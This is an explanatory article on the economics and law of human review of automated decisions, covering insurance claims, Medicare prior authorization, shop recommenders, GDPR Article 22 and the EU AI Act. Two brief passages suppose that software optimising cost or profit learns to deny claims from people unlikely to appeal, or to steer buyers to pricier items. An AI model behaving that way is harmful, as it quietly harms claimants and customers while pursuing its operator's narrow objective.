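Small firms do best with the cheapest system, and full automation is the best choice only at the highest volume. This example ignores the fact that running costs rise with use, but the cost of developing software rises much more slowly than the cost of employing people. This partly explains why shops fully automate their rankings. A company like Shopify can spread the cost of one recommender over millions of merchants, while an insurer may receive only a few hundred claims of an unusual type each year.

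Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy and asked experts how accurately each task must be done. For a firm acting alone, automation made economic sense for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. The 11% share rose sharply when one provider could serve every firm that performs the same task.

The 11% probably understates what insurers can automate now. It covers only computer vision, and the researchers expect a considerably larger share once language models are included. An insurer can also rent a capable general model instead of training its own, which removes much of the fixed cost. The estimate includes labor savings but not the benefit of software making more accurate decisions than the staff it replaces. The study's main point still holds as long as the last few percentage points of accuracy stay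 expensive.

### What the formula leaves out

All of these calculations need a good estimate of q, but a firm usually has only the software's own confidence score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, the software is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence. If the score is poorly calibrated, the threshold sends the wrong cases to people.

Overconfidence is especially harmful because a confident error goes through without review. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that each get three out of four cases right. One assigns its mistaken case a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.8. If a firm automatically approved everything above 0.75, a person would see the first error but not the second. In a simulated diagnostic process with a human reviewer, models trained to avoid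 confident errors had lower average costs than conventionally trained ones.

The score also has to cover the whole decision. If software reads ten figures from a claim form, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%, assuming the errors are independent. A firm that looked only at the separate scores would accept a $3,000 claim that it should review. Some figures should also count more than others. As Lonkar points out, a misread letter in a description may do no harm, while reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 increases the payment tenfold.

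Firms learn about some errors much sooner than others. A shop sees within seconds whether a visitor clicked, and it can compare two rankings on live traffic and drop the worse one the same day. An insurer may not discover a wrongful refusal until an appeal succeeds months later, and will probably never discover it if the claimant gives up. Its records then make q look higher than it is. The insurer can correct this by having people review a random sample of cases, including ones where the software's confidence was high. Each review may cost more than it saves on that case, but together the reviews show whether the threshold is set correctly.

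Lonkar calculates that a firm needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error before it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand. Claims that share a template or come from the same hospital are not independent, so a sample that includes them would have to be larger.

Review also takes time, and the delay may cost more than the reviewer's wages. If waiting for review does $100 of harm on average, adding that to c lowers the threshold for the $3,000 claim from 0.94 to 0.90, and software that is right 92% of the time no longer needs checking. Sahni and colleagues found that 37% of patients, 27% of provider employees and 15% of insurer employees surveyed said prior authorization took more than five days on average. In the AMA's *Prior authorization delays care—and increases health care costs*, 42% of surveyed physicians linked the process to urgent care or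 emergency visits, and 29% linked it to hospitalizations. These answers are recollections from people with strong views on the subject, but they suggest that waiting can do a lot of harm. Online shops don't have time to wait for a human reviewer.

Finally, the formula treats each case separately, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a fault causes an insurer to underpay 200,000 claims by $15 each, no single error is worth a $40 review, yet the claimants lose $3 million in total. Similarly, if a shop makes 10 million recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong, at a cost of 20 cents each, the harm comes to $100,000 a day. Checking every recommendation at 50 cents would cost $5 million a day, whereas a week of an engineer's time to find and fix the fault might cost a few thousand dollars. The shop should therefore pay people to monitor overall results and test changes to the ranking,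 as Taobao's staff do with their dashboard. An insurer needs the same kind of monitoring for its small claims, including those it is right to settle without a person.

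## Ask who pays when the decision is wrong

The calculations so far included everyone's losses, but a firm deciding whether to pay for a review usually considers only its own. An insurer loses money when it pays a claim it does not owe, but when it refuses a claim it does owe, the claimant bears the loss unless they challenge the refusal and win. An insurer can therefore save money by skipping a review that would be well worth its cost if claimants' losses were counted too.

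### What a wrongful refusal costs the insurer

Suppose an insurer refuses a valid claim worth V. Let a be the probability that the claimant appeals, w the probability that the appeal succeeds, and k what losing costs the insurer on top of the claim, such as staff time, interest, legal fees and damages. If the claimant does not appeal, or appeals and fails, the insurer pays nothing. With probability aw, it pays V + k. Its expected cost is therefore

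aw(V + k).

With invented values of $1,000 for V, 0.1 for a, 0.8 for w and $500 for k, the insurer expects to pay 0.08 × $1,500, or $120, on a claim for which it owes $1,000. The formula leaves out the cost of defending appeals that fail, which would add only $2 at $100 per failed appeal.

Refusing stops being profitable when the expected cost reaches V. Setting aw(V + k) equal to V and solving for k gives the break-even point:

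k = V(1 − aw) / (aw).

Here that is $11,500. The table repeats the calculation for other appeal rates, with the remaining values unchanged.

| Probability of an appeal (a) | Insurer's expected cost when k is $500 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $24 | $61,500 |
| 0.1 | $120 | $11,500 |
| 0.5 | $600 | $1,500 |
| 1 | $1,200 | $250 |

If every claimant appealed, a modest penalty would make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so the upper rows are probably closer to reality in health insurance. Anything that makes appeals easier, including software that drafts them, gives the insurer more reason to avoid wrongful refusals.

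Some claimants are also less likely to appeal than others. Someone with a $60 claim and an 80% chance of winning can expect to gain $48, which may not be worth an afternoon on the phone. A seriously ill patient may be too tired to fight for a much larger sum. If an insurer trained software to minimize its total spending on claims and appeals, the software could learn to deny claims from the people least likely to appeal, even if nobody at the company intended it.

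The loss to society is harder to calculate than the insurer's. The insurer keeps the $1,000 and may pass some of it on to other customers through lower premiums, so that money is not lost to society. But the insurer's accounts leave out two kinds of harm. Losing a large sum at a bad moment hurts more than paying premiums does, which is why people buy insurance, and a patient who goes without treatment may suffer harm worth many times the treatment's price.

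These incentives affect which decisions an insurer would choose to have people review. Suppose one in ten of its refusals is wrongful, a review costs $40 and reviewers catch every mistake. Reviewing ten refusals costs the insurer $400, plus another $880 because it now pays $1,000 on a claim that would have cost it an expected $120. If one in ten of its approvals is invalid, reviewing ten of them costs $400 and saves $1,000. An insurer that cared only about these sums would have people check the approvals and let software refuse claims by itself.

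US health insurers say they do the opposite: software approves requests, and clinicians review clinical refusals. The formula must therefore leave out something that matters to them. Taken literally, it also implies that the insurer should refuse every $1,000 claim. No insurer could do that for long, because customers would leave, lawyers would take up their cases and regulators would intervene. Since a, w and k all rise as wrongful refusals become more common, the formula works best for assessing one more refusal by an insurer that pays most of what it owes.

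### Lawsuits, reputation and competition

In many US states, a policyholder can sue an insurer for handling a claim in bad faith and recover damages worth far more than the claim. These damages raise k. In the example, the insurer breaks even once k rises by $11,000, which would happen if one in every hundred successful appeals led to an award of $1.1 million. If half of claimants appealed, one award of $1 million in every thousand successful appeals would be enough.

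An honest mistake is generally not bad faith. To prove bad faith, policyholders usually have to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing the claim and either knew this or did not care. An isolated software error may not meet that standard, but an insurer that keeps using software it knows is faulty is at much greater risk. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, by lawyers at the firm Cohen Ziffer, argues that software designed to optimize payouts may strengthen a bad-faith claim, and advises policyholders to seek the software's training data in court. A person who reviews refusals carefully gives the insurer a better defense, because the file then contains a reason that someone can explain to a judge.

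This deterrent is much weaker in US health insurance. A federal law, ERISA, covers most health plans that private employers provide and generally limits patients to recovering the benefit the plan should have paid, sometimes with legal fees. For these patients, k may be little more than the cost of handling the dispute.

A damaged reputation can cost an insurer money even when nobody appeals. Suppose half of wrongly refused customers switch to a competitor, and each would have brought in $500 of future profit. Each wrongful refusal then costs the insurer another $250 on average, raising the total in the example from $120 to $370. That is still far below $1,000, but publicity can multiply the loss if a refused customer's story puts off people who have never made a claim. After Lemonade's own posts about its claims software drew widespread criticism online, the company promised that AI would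 not reject claims.

Customers say they want a person involved. Recamara's *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* reports on Insurity's February 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US adults. Insurity sells software to property and casualty insurers.

| Question about AI in insurance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would let AI generate a quote | 46% |
| Comfortable with AI tracking the status of a claim | 39% |
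| Comfortable with AI filing a claim for them | 22% |
| Comfortable with AI canceling or renewing a policy | 16% |
| Less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly uses AI | 36% |

Nearly half also said they distrust AI that decides on claim approvals, fraud flags or policy changes. But people are becoming more accepting. The share less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly uses AI fell from 44% a year earlier, and the share who think it's a good idea for their insurer to use AI to improve services rose from 20% to 39%.

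It is unclear how much these opinions affect what people buy. Customers can compare premiums in minutes but have little way of knowing how an insurer will treat a claim, and many never make a large one. Someone whose employer chose their health plan may have no alternative. Competition can make matters worse, because an insurer that refuses more claims can afford to charge less, and most shoppers mainly see the price. The survey also asked about insurers that use AI *publicly*, so an insurer could respond by saying less about its software instead of hiring reviewers.

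### The case for strict review

Approving too much care also hurts people other than the insurer. Policyholders and taxpayers pay for treatments that do patients no good, and some of those treatments carry risks. Strict review is worthwhile only if it saves enough to justify the care that patients lose.

The best evidence comes from Medicare's drug plans. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) used the fact that Medicare assigns some people to drug plans at random. The study focuses on people who receive a subsidy because of their low incomes, according to a summary from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, *New study finds Medicare’s prior authorization bureaucracy produces program savings*. Plans differ in which drugs require prior authorization. Because the assignment was random, differences in the use of a drug between plans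 probably reflect the plans' rules rather than the patients' health.

Requiring prior authorization cut the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients affected took a related drug instead, and half took none. Without the restrictions, Medicare's drug spending would rise by $96 a year per person enrolled, or 3.6%, while paperwork costs would fall by $10, so strict review saved a net $86 or so per person. A brief on the study from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the same university, stresses that the main effect was on drug use rather than wasted administrative effort.

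Whether the patients were worse off depends on how much the missing drugs would have helped them. In an earlier version of the paper, Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023) compared the savings with what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without, and concluded that the savings were probably larger. Willingness to pay is a reasonable measure for many purchases, but it can understate how much a drug would help poor patients. Someone with very little money may be unwilling to pay $200 for a drug that would do them far more than $200 worth of good. Patients also often cannot judge how much a drug would help.

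The study also measures the effect of requiring approval, so it cannot show whether a person or software should decide the requests. Some of the drop in use may come from doctors who chose another drug to avoid the paperwork. Their patients never receive a refusal, so they have nothing to appeal and no reviewer can help them. An insurer with an excellent record on appeals could still be discouraging requests for restricted drugs that patients need.

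Other ways of controlling spending also have drawbacks. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief contrasts the United States with health systems that make patients wait for care. An insurer that dropped prior authorization would probably raise premiums or cover fewer treatments. Strict review can therefore benefit customers as a group, provided the insurer also corrects wrongful refusals, but the savings on drug spending give it no reason to correct them.

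### Who takes the blame

An insurer can also benefit from a reviewer who never changes a decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work alongside automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

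One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly the plane by hand at high altitude. They handled it badly, and public discussion focused on their errors. Elish argues that automation had left the pilots with little practice at the task they suddenly had to perform.

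A claims reviewer could end up in a similar position. Suppose software marks 300 claims for refusal and a nurse has to sign all the refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If one patient suffers serious harm, the company can truthfully say that a qualified professional reviewed the case, and the nurse has to explain a decision that the software largely made. Each signature costs the company a few dollars and may spare it a lot of public anger.

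The nurse's signature protects the company less in court, because employers are usually liable for what employees do at work. But it may help the company show that it had a process, which would lower both w and k. A firm can then have a financial reason to employ reviewers even if they prevent no errors and would be pure waste under the review threshold.

Personal responsibility can also make reviewers more careful. A doctor who could lose a license for signing a reckless denial has a reason to read the file, and may be more willing to stand up to a manager who wants faster decisions. Holding the doctor responsible seems fair only if the doctor has the time and authority to refuse to sign.

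### Paying contractors from the savings

A reviewer's employer may profit directly from refusals. Medicare has been testing such an arrangement since January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot. Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorization. In the pilot, six private technology companies, one for each state, use AI and clinical staff to decide whether to authorize treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors may skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

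CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out how the companies earn their money. For each refusal that stands, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare pays in that state when a patient receives the treatment. It then subtracts a discount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, pays the company a quarter of what remains, and adjusts the result for quality:

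payment = 25% × average spending × (1 − discount) × quality multiplier.

The multiplier is 100% for companies with good quality scores, 95% for those with middling scores and 90% for those with the worst. For a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000, with a hypothetical 15% discount, a company earns nothing if it approves the treatment. If it refuses, it earns $212.50 with a good quality score or $191.25 with the worst possible score.

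A company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if Medicare ends up paying the claim after an appeal, but it owes the patient nothing extra. In the earlier formula, k is therefore mainly the cost of handling the case again. If that cost is $40 and every challenge to a wrongful refusal succeeds, the company still makes money on wrongful refusals unless doctors and patients challenge at least 84% of them, because 16% of $212.50 is about equal to 84% of $40.

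CMS defends the design in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician each time. The company pays for every extra review but receives at most one payment per patient and treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the program. Removal could be a serious threat, since the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 and a company expelled in its first year would lose years of income. The 10% cut for poor quality is a much weaker threat, although it applies to everything the company earns in a quarter, not just to what it earns from wrong decisions.

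The clinicians work for companies that earn money only from refusals, which makes their review less independent. Under the rules, a refusal needs a clinician's confirmation but an approval does not. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid for the cost of their reviews. Those contractors have no direct financial stake in the outcome.

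In the first results from Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, patients in the six pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from January to June 2026, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarizes the study, in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared electronic health records from those states with records from the rest of the country. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly, according to Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026), so it is less likely that something else in those states caused the drop. The records also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

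Neprash says the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which is the key question. The drop in care was largest in the first three months and then shrank, perhaps because doctors learned how to get requests approved or because some patients' treatment was only delayed.

Many patients certainly waited. CMS expects an answer within three days, but records that the digital rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson also reports an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain as they waited. These complaints come from people with reason to be angry, and they do not show how common such cases were.

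Refusals were also frequent at some companies. EFF found that two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the program's guidance. A high refusal rate is what one would expect from a company that profits from refusing, but it does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these treatments on suspicion of waste.

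Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, does not fit that explanation. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. It had nothing to gain from approvals, at least in the short run. Rushed preparation may explain much of the pilot's trouble, as the companies argue. CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about delays, missing paperwork or refusals. Genzeon, the contractor for New Jersey, replied that it took full responsibility for its backlog and had fixed most of the causes.

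The payment rule may also influence which treatments the companies review most closely. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of Medicare's spending on the treatments in the pilot, and that rising prices explain most of the growth. Since a company's payment rises with the price of the treatment, refusing one expensive skin substitute can earn it as much as refusing many injections. This benefits Medicare if the expensive treatments are also the wasteful ones, but it is a problem for a patient with a severe wound who needs a skin substitute.

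A different payment rule could remove most of this conflict. If CMS paid a flat fee for each decision, a company would earn the same whether it approved or refused. It would then want to decide as quickly as possible, though. CMS could also take back more than the original payment when a refusal proves wrong, which would raise k directly. With a penalty of $500 on top of the $40, the company in the example would lose money once doctors and patients successfully challenged about 28% of its wrongful refusals, instead of 84%.

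### When a bad recommendation is good for the shop

An online shop usually loses along with its customers when it recommends the wrong product. If the home feed shows hiking boots to someone who wants running shoes, the customer scrolls past and the shop misses a sale. The shop therefore has its own reasons to find and fix these errors, and it can spot them quickly in its sales figures.

This stops working when a recommendation profits the shop at the customer's expense. Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles, one for $30 with a profit of $3 and another for $45 with a profit of $12. If the ranking puts the $45 kettle first and the customer buys it, the customer overpays by $15 and the shop earns $9 more. The shop records the recommendation as a success. If the software learns from profit, it will make the same suggestion to the next visitor.

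Advertising creates a similar conflict, because a ranking that adds an item's advertising value to its recommendation score can move a worse product above a better one. The customer is even less likely to notice than a refused claimant, who at least receives a letter. The buyer of the $45 kettle may never learn that the cheaper one existed, so a would be close to zero in the formula for wrongful refusals.

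A customer who overpays for a kettle loses little and has some protection. Customers can search by price, look at another shop or return what they bought, and a shop that overcharges too often will lose customers. But a million customers who each pay $15 too much lose $15 million in total, and individual losses can be larger on more expensive products.

Having a shop employee approve each recommendation would not help much, even if the shop could afford it, because the employee would probably judge the ranking by the same sales figures. The shop would have to measure something else, such as how often it ranks a cheaper product below an equally good expensive one, and accept lower profits when it fixes the problem.

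## Check whether European and British law requires a person

A firm that profits from a wrongful refusal has little financial reason to pay for a review that would prevent it, so lawmakers sometimes require one. The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone.

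Article 22 covers any software that uses personal data, whether or not the firm calls it AI, so it also covers a chatbot that rejects claims using fixed rules. A firm that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 applies if software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The firm then needs one of three exceptions and usually has to offer safeguards too. The table applies these tests to three decisions that take effect without an employee looking at the case.

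| Test | Product recommendation | Loan refusal | Home insurance claim refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does software decide alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the effect legal or similarly significant? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, except perhaps for very small claims |
| Does an exception apply? | Usually not needed | Only if automation is necessary for the contract, a law authorizes it or the applicant explicitly consents | Only on the same grounds |
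| What must the firm offer? | Usually nothing under Article 22 | Usually human review on request and a way to contest the refusal | Usually the same |

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. The EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to be meaningfully involved and to consider all the relevant data. A nurse who has 96 seconds to sign each refusal would probably not meet that standard, and the refusals would then legally count as fully automated.

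The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber in 2023. Uber had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

The second test is the decision's effect on the person. Canceling someone's contract has a legal effect. Under the guidelines, whether another effect is similarly significant depends on how much the decision affects the person's circumstances, behavior or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

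The preamble does not mention insurance claims, but refusing to pay for a burned house is at least as serious as refusing a loan. A $60 claim is harder to classify because the loss is small but the insurer may be withholding money it owes under a contract. In a 2021 case against Ola, a ride-hailing company, an Amsterdam court held that Article 22 covered automatic deductions from drivers' earnings, so an insurer would be unwise to assume that Article 22 never covers small sums.

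Most recommendations fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too slight. Under the guidelines, the same is true of typical targeted advertising, such as a fashion retailer's advertisement aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. An unsuitable shoe recommendation in a home feed has even less effect.

Some advertising can have a significant effect, however. The relevant factors in the guidelines are how intrusively the firm tracks people across websites and devices, what those people expect, how the firm delivers the advertisement, and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. One example in the guidelines is a person in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and goes further into debt. A shop that promotes expensive credit alongside its products could therefore come under Article 22, even if the same software usually recommends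 ordinary household goods. Personalized prices can also have a significant effect if they are high enough to prevent someone from buying.

### When a firm may automate an important decision

The first exception allows a fully automated decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a firm cannot use this exception if it could achieve the same goal effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. An insurer that already employs adjusters to refuse claims would find it hard to explain why software must refuse them alone. Its argument would be stronger if 50,000 households claimed in the week after a storm, because the guidelines accept that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical.

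Explicit consent is another exception, but people must be free to withhold it. An insurer that refused to look at a claim until the claimant agreed to an automated decision would probably not have valid consent. It could instead offer a choice between an immediate answer from software and a slower one from an adjuster. The remaining exception covers decisions authorized by EU or national law, which must include suitable protection for the people affected.

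A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also gives the person a right to an explanation.

A firm therefore has two lawful ways to handle refusals. It can have a person decide before the refusal takes effect, or it can fully automate the refusal under an exception and provide human review afterward to people who ask for it.

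Health insurers face a further restriction because Article 22 forbids fully automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use of the data for reasons of substantial public interest. Being necessary for the contract is not enough to justify automation. A home insurer can therefore automate the refusal of a claim for a stolen bicycle more easily than a health insurer can automate the refusal of a claim for back surgery.

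### When a score counts as the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another decides what to do with it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in case C-634/21, involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, described its method only in general terms.

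SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the lender might not be able to give her one. Treating the score itself as a decision means the agency must meet the conditions in Article 22. The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, so a firm must comply even if nobody objects.

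This reasoning could apply to insurance too. Suppose a software company gives each claim a fraud score and an insurer refuses nearly every claim that scores above 90. Calculating the score may then count as a decision by the software company, even though the insurer's adjuster signs the refusal. If the adjuster uses the score only to decide which documents to request, and then judges the claim on the evidence, the software company has a much better defense.

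The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low override rate would be ambiguous evidence, because a reviewer who changes one outcome in 200 may be signing without reading, or the software may be right in the other 199 cases. To tell which, an investigator would have to look at what reviewers did with the cases the software got wrong.

### Germany's rule for insurance claims

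Germany has used the exception for national laws to write a rule for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which has applied since 2018, allows an insurer to grant a claimant's request using software alone. The insurer does not have to obtain consent or show that automation was necessary.

Section 37 helps insurers pay people who are not their customers. If one driver damages another's car, the second driver may claim from the first driver's insurer without a contract with it. The insurer then has difficulty relying on the contract exception, but section 37 lets its software pay the claim in full.

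Section 37 allows automatic refusals only when the insurer is applying binding rules on fees for medical treatment. If a doctor bills a privately insured patient €300 for a treatment that the official fee schedule prices at €240, the insurer's software may pay €240 and refuse the remaining €60 without an employee looking at the bill. The insurer must tell the patient, no later than when they learn of the refusal, that they can ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Section 37 also allows the software to use health data, with suitable safeguards.

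If the software refused to pay because it classed the treatment as medically unnecessary, section 37 would not cover the decision. It also would not cover an automatic decision to refuse a homeowner's claim for a flooded kitchen, or to pay half the amount claimed. The insurer would have to rely on contract or consent, or leave the decision to an employee.

German law thus makes it easiest to automate the decisions that claimants are least likely to dispute. The exception for medical fees also makes sense, because comparing a bill with a fixed schedule requires much less judgment than deciding whether a patient needs surgery. But the software can still apply the wrong fee code, and a patient owed the missing €60 has to notice the mistake and ask for help.

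### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that firms may make such decisions under the same three exceptions. It would also let a firm use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

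Opponents criticised both changes. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that replacing the prohibition with a conditional permission would weaken Article 22 as a safeguard and give firms much more discretion over what is necessary for a contract.

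The change to the contract exception would probably matter more in practice. Rewording a ban with three exceptions as a permission with the same three conditions would allow the same decisions, although a court may interpret exceptions to a ban more narrowly. If the fact that a person could make a decision no longer counted against automating it, an insurer with a hundred adjusters could more easily justify automatic refusals. Claimants could still ask for a person afterward, so human review would happen after a complaint instead of before a refusal.

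The governments of the EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position several times. Their first draft, from February 2026, appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A milder version of the changes returned in April. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note accompanying the second draft, explains that the new version keeps the prohibition and its three exceptions but moves the clarification about contracts to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Under that recital, a firm would not have to show that *only* software could make the decision.

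The change is weaker in a recital, because a recital cannot override an article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear enough for this one to make a difference. A further draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026), kept the recital, the right to human intervention, and the restriction on using health data. It also kept the exception for national laws, which Germany's insurance rule relies on.

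The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a news report by White from an association of privacy professionals, covers the position's provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents but does not mention Article 22. A firm that hopes to rely on a looser contract exception should check the document, since other provisions changed considerably after the spring. In April, for example, the Council planned to delete a new article on using personal data to develop AI. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October position includes such an article.

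That article would let firms develop and run AI on personal data without consent if their legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned, who could still object. It might make it easier to train a recommender or a claims model, but firms would still need to involve a person when Article 22 requires one.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's objections included parts of the cookie rules. Until the changes take effect, firms have to follow the existing Article 22.

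### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some uses and sets the strictest requirements for those it lists as high-risk. The table shows how the Act classifies the decisions discussed here.

| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
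| Setting prices for home or car insurance | No |
| Deciding claims for a private insurer | No |
| Deciding eligibility for public benefits, including health care, for a public authority | Yes |
| Recommending products | No |

The list puts underwriting under closer control than claims. An AI system that decides how much a person pays for life insurance is high-risk, but a system is not high-risk just because it decides whether to pay the family after a death. This difference is hard to justify by the harm an error could do, because a customer who gets an unfair price may find another insurer, while a family whose claim is refused can only dispute the refusal.

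Claims software can still be high-risk for other reasons. A system that tried to read a claimant's emotions from a video would be on the list. A public health insurer may also count as a public authority when it decides whether a patient is entitled to care. The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a simple check on whether a policy has lapsed falls outside it, though Article 22 may still apply.

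The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require a person to approve each decision. Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. Firms that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before first using a system for credit assessment or for life or health insurance pricing, a firm must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work.

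In Baum and Laux's terms, a firm can satisfy the AI Act with a switch but usually needs a gate to avoid Article 22. For example, a life insurer could let software accept and decline applicants while trained staff monitored the results and intervened when something looked wrong. That might be enough for the AI Act, but each applicant would still receive a fully automated decision, so the insurer would also need an exception under Article 22.

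These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments took effect in July. A system already on the market by the new start date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so an insurer's old pricing model could remain exempt for years.

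### Insurance supervisors and claims software

Insurance law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. In August 2025 EIOPA published an *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* for the national authorities that supervise insurers. It deals with AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, including most claims software. The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance laws and creates no new legal duties. Those laws already require insurers to manage their risks and treat customers fairly.

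EIOPA expects an insurer to assess how much harm each system could do and to match its controls to the risk. Relevant factors include how sensitive the data are, how many customers the system affects and how independently it acts. Software that refuses claims needs much more supervision than software that sorts incoming emails. The controls include human oversight and checks on data, record-keeping, fairness and accuracy. If the insurer cannot fully explain how a model reaches its results, it may have to compensate with closer human oversight.

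The opinion lets insurers decide where to involve people in the process. An insurer could have an employee approve every refusal, or audit a sample and investigate complaints. This flexibility suits an industry whose claims range from lost suitcases to destroyed factories. It also means that a claimant cannot use the opinion to demand that a person review the claim before the insurer refuses it.

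### European rules for recommendations

For online shops, EU law emphasizes information and choice more than human review. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, including marketplaces where other businesses sell, to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways to order results, users must be able to switch between them easily. Small companies are generally exempt, and these rules do not apply to a shop that sells only its own goods.

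Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules once the Commission designates them as very large. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. For example, a large marketplace could let visitors see products ranked by price or overall popularity instead of by predictions from their own clicks. The platforms must also assess whether their recommenders create wider risks, such as harm to consumers or children, and reduce any they find.

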